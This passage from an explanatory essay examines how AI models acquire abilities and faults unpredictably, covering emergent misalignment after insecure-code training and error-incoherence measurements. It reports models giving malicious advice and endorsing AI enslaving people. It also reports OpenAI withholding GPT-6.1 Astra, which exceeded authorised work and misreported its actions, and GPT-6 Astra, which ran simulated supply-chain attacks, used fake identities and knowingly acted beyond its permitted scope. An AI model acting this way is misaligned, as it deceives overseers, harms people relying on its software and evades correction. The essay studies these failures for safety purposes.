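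A jump between two models may therefore be partly luck. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next size up. Someone who trains one network of each size has a 56% chance (0.8 × 0.7) of seeing failure followed by success, which looks like a sudden new ability. The reverse has a 6% chance (0.2 × 0.3) and looks as though growth has destroyed the ability.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether their scoring had created the two groups. They replaced the all-or-nothing score with the largest error on any single token of the answer, which changes smoothly, and still found two groups. They also gave new random weights to the last attention layer and the output layer of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, then trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the material was exam questions, some runs scored close to zero because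 they had not learned the multiple-choice format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With the same mixture, a model three times as large reached about that level or better in every run. Resetting two layers gives weaker evidence than training whole models from the beginning, which would have cost far more. The average error on the training text did not split into two groups, so developers could have predicted that error accurately without knowing which runs would learn the format.

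*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar randomness within training runs. It used ten versions of each of five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million weights, and copies of each version saved at different stages of training. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, when the network learned to direct its attention in a pattern the task required. Watching for these patterns might give developers some warning if they know which ones a task needs.

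In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, single-layer networks perfectly added numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but never learned to add longer ones, however wide the networks were. Loosemore was right in this case that adjusting or enlarging a design may never supply what it lacks. But what these networks lacked was easy to find, because adding layers made it possible to add longer numbers. His warning would be harder to answer if a design lacked something that nobody had listed as a choice.

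Overall AI progress looks much smoother than this. Epoch AI, the research institute where Besiroglu and his co-authors did their refit, combines many test results into a single capability index, and the best score on it rose steadily through September 2026. Such an index can rise steadily even when single tasks show sudden jumps. Suppose it averages 100 tasks, each of which goes from failure to success at some level of computation, and each doubling of computation adds five successes. The average rises by five points per doubling, but it cannot be used to predict which five tasks come next. The index also follows the best models from year to year, and their developers keep changing the designs, data and training methods. Its steady rise therefore does not show that a large copy of one design can be predicted from a small one.

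### Learning the wrong rule

Ability tests measure whether a model can do something, but two equally able models may behave differently in situations their training did not settle. Zhao and colleagues studied a simple case in which networks turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Only new sentences of a different type could show which rule a network had learned.

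In one experiment, networks with three layers scored around 70% on the new sentences because they applied neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule. A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little reason to expect a complete failure, so this is a small example of the kind of trouble Loosemore predicted.

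Betley and colleagues found a more worrying example of a model learning a broader rule than its trainers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they took language models that had already learned to behave acceptably and trained them further on programming answers with hidden security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to behave badly in conversations about other subjects. Some gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave people. This broad change did not appear when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The rule the models learned therefore depended on both the code and what it implied about the assistant writing it.

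The original examples fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a general one, to act against the user. In a follow-up, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions of this kind. They could produce a model with only the narrow fault, but the general fault was the more stable solution. In the terms of the 2007 dispute, the general fault is an unwanted attractor of training. Goertzel had recognised in the 1990s that a mind could settle as firmly into a bad pattern as into a good one.

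Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also looked for better solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the narrow training data equally well and behaved better in general. This supports the idea that the basin is wide, though a different method might find solutions they missed.

The damage was broad but uneven, so a few test questions could miss it. However, Zhang and colleagues could partly predict where it would appear. Before the harmful training, they recorded the activity inside a model as it processed each test question, and this activity helped to predict how badly the trained model would answer. This check doesn't require a larger model. The surprise came from how training generalises rather than from size alone, and once researchers know about this kind of surprise, they can look for it in cheap experiments.

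### Consistent and erratic mistakes

A model that behaves badly may do so in the same way every time or in a different way on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts. They called the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

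Suppose the right outcome counts as 0, a particular fault counts as 1, and the model commits the fault with probability p. The average squared error is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1 − p). The incoherent share, which is the variance divided by the average squared error, is therefore 1 − p. It is 10% for a model that commits the fault nine times in ten and 90% for one that commits it once in ten. So a model can become safer and more "incoherent" at the same time because it commits the fault less often.

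Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more their errors varied between attempts. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Both had almost the same average accuracy, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent. Loosemore had expected a system to lose its coherence when it ran by itself for long periods. These results are modest evidence for a version of that concern, although his own explanation was about truth values.

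Size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, made fewer mistakes on exam questions of every difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The drop in mistakes can't fully explain that trend, because it would have made the mistakes on easy questions more erratic too.

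In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended closer to that point, but their systematic error (bias) fell faster with size than their inconsistent error (variance).

Averaging several attempts reduces variance, the erratic part of the error. If the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.06, the average of six independent attempts has a variance of 0.01, so the total error falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with up to 32 answers per question. But averaging doesn't reduce bias, and an agent can't average actions it has already taken.

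They concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with a known right answer, where they thought the training objective matched what people wanted. They warned that a badly chosen objective could cause most of the error as models improve, since a more capable model would follow it more closely. The models they tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

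### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release the model GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the model sometimes went beyond the work people had authorised without asking for further instructions. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify.

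The faults may have been connected with an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it from doing unsafe or unauthorised things. A model that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle is more likely than one that gives up to use a method its user would have forbidden. Greater persistence could therefore improve a model's test scores and also make its conduct worse.

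Earlier models had already shown signs of this problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often OpenAI's models carried out a simulated supply-chain attack without approval. Such an attack slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-5.5 never carried out the attack in a smaller set of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.1, did so in 29.2%. These results gave reason to expect unauthorised actions from the next model, so the decision to scrap its release is not evidence that the problem was unforeseeable.

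But OpenAI could not tell from the trend whether GPT-6.1 Astra would be acceptable. The company had planned a launch and dropped it after testing the finished model. The AISI figures also compare successive versions, whose training may have differed in many ways, rather than one design at several sizes. Nobody has a scaling law for the rate of unauthorised actions like the one for average error.

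Such a formula is hard to find for rare faults, because a small model can have the fault and still pass every test. The fault is then present in the small system, as Porter would have hoped, but the developers don't see it, as Loosemore expected. They can run more tests, but they first have to think of a situation that might trigger the fault.

The AISI results also show that developers can't assume a model that misbehaves unpredictably will do so incompetently. If all the runs had repeated one scenario, the formula for error-incoherence would class about 71% of GPT-6 Astra's error as variance, because the model attacked in some runs and not in others. But within a run it could be well organised. It sometimes invented false identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway.

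Tests of a finished model can also mislead. AISI ran its simulations without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model might have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. GPT-6.1 Astra also did not always report its actions accurately, so testers who relied on its reports would have missed some of what it did. Testers need separate records of the model's actions and enough time to read them.
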